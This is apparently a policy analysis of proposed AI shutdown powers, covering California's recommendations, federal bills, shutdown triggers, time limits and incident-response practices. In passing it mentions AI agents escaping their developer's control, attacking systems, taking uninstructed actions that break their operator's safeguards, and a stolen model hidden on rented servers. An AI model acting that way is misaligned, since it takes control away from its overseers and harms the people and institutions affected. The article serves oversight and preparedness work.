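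The panel also recommended several measures that would help before a shutdown. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can turn them off. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. California would license independent auditors and could assign them to developers, so that companies no longer chose their own. A METR staff member told the state senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

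Some of these auditors would need a lot of computing power. The panel proposed funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could limit how far developers use AI to design its successors.

Governor Gavin Newsom wants legislators to act on AI safety bills within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He set that goal on 23 November, but legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December. The state constitution then bars either house from acting on an ordinary bill for 30 days, unless three quarters of members vote to waive the wait. The auditing nonprofit AVERI has urged Newsom to call a special session, where this wait does not apply.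 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

Congress could override some of this. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised plan would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet published the new text.

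### What should trigger a shutdown?

"Imminent" danger is hard to recognise in an unfamiliar technology, even though it is easy to write into a law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the California and federal proposals assume somebody can recognise an approaching catastrophe. In June, officials and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was serious.

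Numerical thresholds make a trigger clearer but can delay it. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths is easy to apply, but it can be met only after people have died. Anthropic's draft applies its thresholds to predicted harm. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials could act before the harm occurred, but they would have to persuade a judge of their forecast. The draft would also bar all other federal agencies from suspending the model.

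Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since the government took Anthropic's model offline without going to court. Still, judges can issue emergency orders within a day, so the main delay would probably be preparing the evidence. That delay might be acceptable for a disputed jailbreak but dangerous for an agent already attacking hospitals.

The Atlantic Council would also require officials to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before a shutdown and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. CAISI would evaluate the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could enforce a restriction only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria in advance, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal.

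Published criteria could make decisions faster because officials would not have to invent a standard during the emergency. But requiring a finding of *ongoing* harm would slow some decisions. If testers discovered that a model could help users make a biological weapon, officials would have to wait until somebody was using it that way. A rule that also covered credible, imminent harm would avoid this problem, though it would bring back some disagreement over what counts as imminent.

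### The risk that emergency powers outlast the emergency

Many state emergency laws define disasters broadly enough that a governor might apply them to AI. The Cato Institute warns that some of these laws let governors suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. It draws on the pandemic, when Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the arguments more partisan.

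For AI, Cato recommends an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. An emergency declaration would lapse unless legislators approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. The law would list the powers available and leave out the most sweeping ones. Cato argues that none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. The time limit wouldn't, since legislators would vote afterwards, but the independent finding might, because it could take days unless the experts were already on call and had access to the model.

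In both 2020 and 2026, officials found it easier to impose restrictions than to end them, and time limits could help with this. The Atlantic Council suggests that AI shutdown orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence.

That limit would not have changed the halts of Fable 5, ChatGPT or Grok, because each ended within 30 days. It would matter in a longer dispute. But finding out why a model misbehaved can take months, so officials might have no new evidence after 30 days even if the old danger remained. A law could let them renew an order once while agreed tests were still running.

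The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. A company could challenge an order in court, but it would probably have to stay offline until the court suspended the order or the secretary withdrew it.

Leaving the law unchanged would not remove the risk of abuse. In another article, the Cato Institute notes that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, expects the government to use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cato argues that a president could punish a developer for politically unwelcome output without publishing a reason. Companies can challenge such an order in court, contrary to Cato's claim, as Legion LegalTech did over the Fable 5 order. But a lawsuit is slow protection for a company that has already lost access to its software, and a law with clear limits could protect companies better than the present arrangement.

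### Would a kill switch slow innovation?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing to be safer. He also argues that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, who could gain an advantage, and thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the act immediately against a cyberattack.

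He is probably right about some attacks. When Hugging Face reported its intruder in July, nobody outside OpenAI could have told the government whose model to halt. The power would be more useful once officials had identified a developer that refused to act.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can already cut off its customers, so keeping an off switch seems inexpensive. Uncertainty about when the government might order a shutdown is likely to cost more, especially for hospitals and banks that depend on the model. The bill calls for officials to consider moving such users to a backup or an earlier version.

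In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers with reliable controls will be able to sell to more cautious customers. His argument is plausible for companies that sell to power stations, but the developer of a chatbot used for writing birthday messages may gain little from such controls.

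Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure.

In 2010 lawmakers abandoned a proposed internet kill switch, partly because they feared that central control could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. The AI version is less centralised. According to Anadolu Agency, officials would order a shutdown but the developer would carry it out, and officials would have no direct access to its servers. A hacker could not turn off every model by breaking into one government computer, but officials might still order a shutdown because of a false warning.

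### Writing the procedures and practising them

A shutdown power is of limited use if the company's staff don't know what to shut down. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are voluntary, though the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

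Several of the practices address mistakes that OpenAI made before the July attack. In June, its on-call staff let a test continue after a correct alert. The agencies recommend scoring an incident's severity, automatically stopping the agent involved and pausing similar agents. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests with new protections that failed within about a day. Under the new practices, a company would replay the incident before resuming tests, to check that its improved controls would have caught it.

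The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. Near-misses are a separate category, so companies can report them before anyone is hurt. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. A company might need a different procedure for a jailbreak or a stolen model, even though some technical steps would be the same.

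The practices partly meet a need that RAND identified in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). RAND divides the response into detecting a loss of control, escalating the warning to people who can act, and containing the system. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs before an emergency. A common definition is useful, but someone still has to be available at any hour to decide whether an ambiguous alert meets it.

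Wasil and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024, borrowing from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly when or how they will arise. Their proposal to assemble experts within 48 hours depends on earlier preparation. Officials can choose the experts in advance, arrange security clearances and contracts, and agree how the experts will get access to the model, since this paperwork could otherwise take up the first two days.

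US officials have started some of this work. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which participants talked through an imaginary incident. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft guide to sharing information. The exercises concerned cyber incidents involving AI systems, so they did not test whether a government could find and halt a model that had escaped its developer.

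In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" for NIST in their slides, *AI Incident Management*. The slides quote the AI Action Plan, the July 2025 strategy in which the administration told agencies to add AI to their existing incident response plans. The ten practices followed five months after the slides and nearly 15 months after the strategy. So even a voluntary procedure can take longer to prepare than most of the emergency programmes of 2020 took to start.

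A good exercise would include an actual shutdown. A developer could start copies of a model in an isolated network, tell staff to stop them all, and time how long staff take to find the last one. The exercise could also simulate a stolen password or a cloud provider that doesn't respond. It would show whether the company can do what California wants it to demonstrate, and a failure would do far less harm than one during an attack.

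### Authority and capacity

Most of these proposals combine a legal power with some practical preparation, but in very different proportions:

| Proposal | Authority it would add | Capacity it would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders, subpoenas and fines | Shutdown controls at developers, but no money for CISA |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspension orders | A Commerce Department post and licensed assessors |
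| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders and fines | Outside checks on developers |
| California's recommendations | State shutdown orders | Auditors, computing power and proven shutdown controls |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Halts through a court | Registered outside evaluators |
| The ten federal practices | None | Procedures at companies that adopt them |
| CISA's exercises and guide | None | Practice in sharing information |
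| Atlantic Council's proposals | Clearer rules and limits for existing powers | A larger CAISI |

The Kill Switch Act is the clearest case of a bill that gives an agency authority without enough capacity to use it. CISA would have to define which companies the bill covers, write technical rules, investigate incidents and check that companies had complied. The agency has lost a third of its staff, and the bill provides no new money. If CISA were too busy to review a company's appeal within five days, the shutdown order would stand. The staff shortage would therefore hinder the correction of a mistaken shutdown more than it would delay a shutdown.

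Licensing auditors in California would add capacity, but it would not train new ones, so the new organisations would compete for the same people as CAISI, UK AISI and the developers. At first, the state might gain more from giving experienced testers permanent access and computing power than from licensing many new firms.

The House of Representatives has also set up an informal source of expertise. More than two dozen members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. It would rely on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus could get good information to Congress quickly, but it would not give CAISI more people to run tests.

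The proposals focus on halting models, which already took less than five hours in June. A better legal power would still help against a developer that refused to comply, but the slowest tasks were noticing incidents, working out what agents had done and writing new tests. California's 48-hour deadline would start only when a company knew of an incident, so it would do little to prevent delays like the months in which nobody noticed Anthropic's false visa applications.

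The slow tasks need money and routine work more than emergency powers. CAISI could write longer tests before models become too capable for the current ones, and developers could keep their records in a form that outside investigators can search. If access had been agreed in advance, investigators like METR's might not have needed three visits to get complete data. Finding a stolen model on a few rented servers would still be difficult, because none of the proposals would let officials tell which cloud customer was running it.
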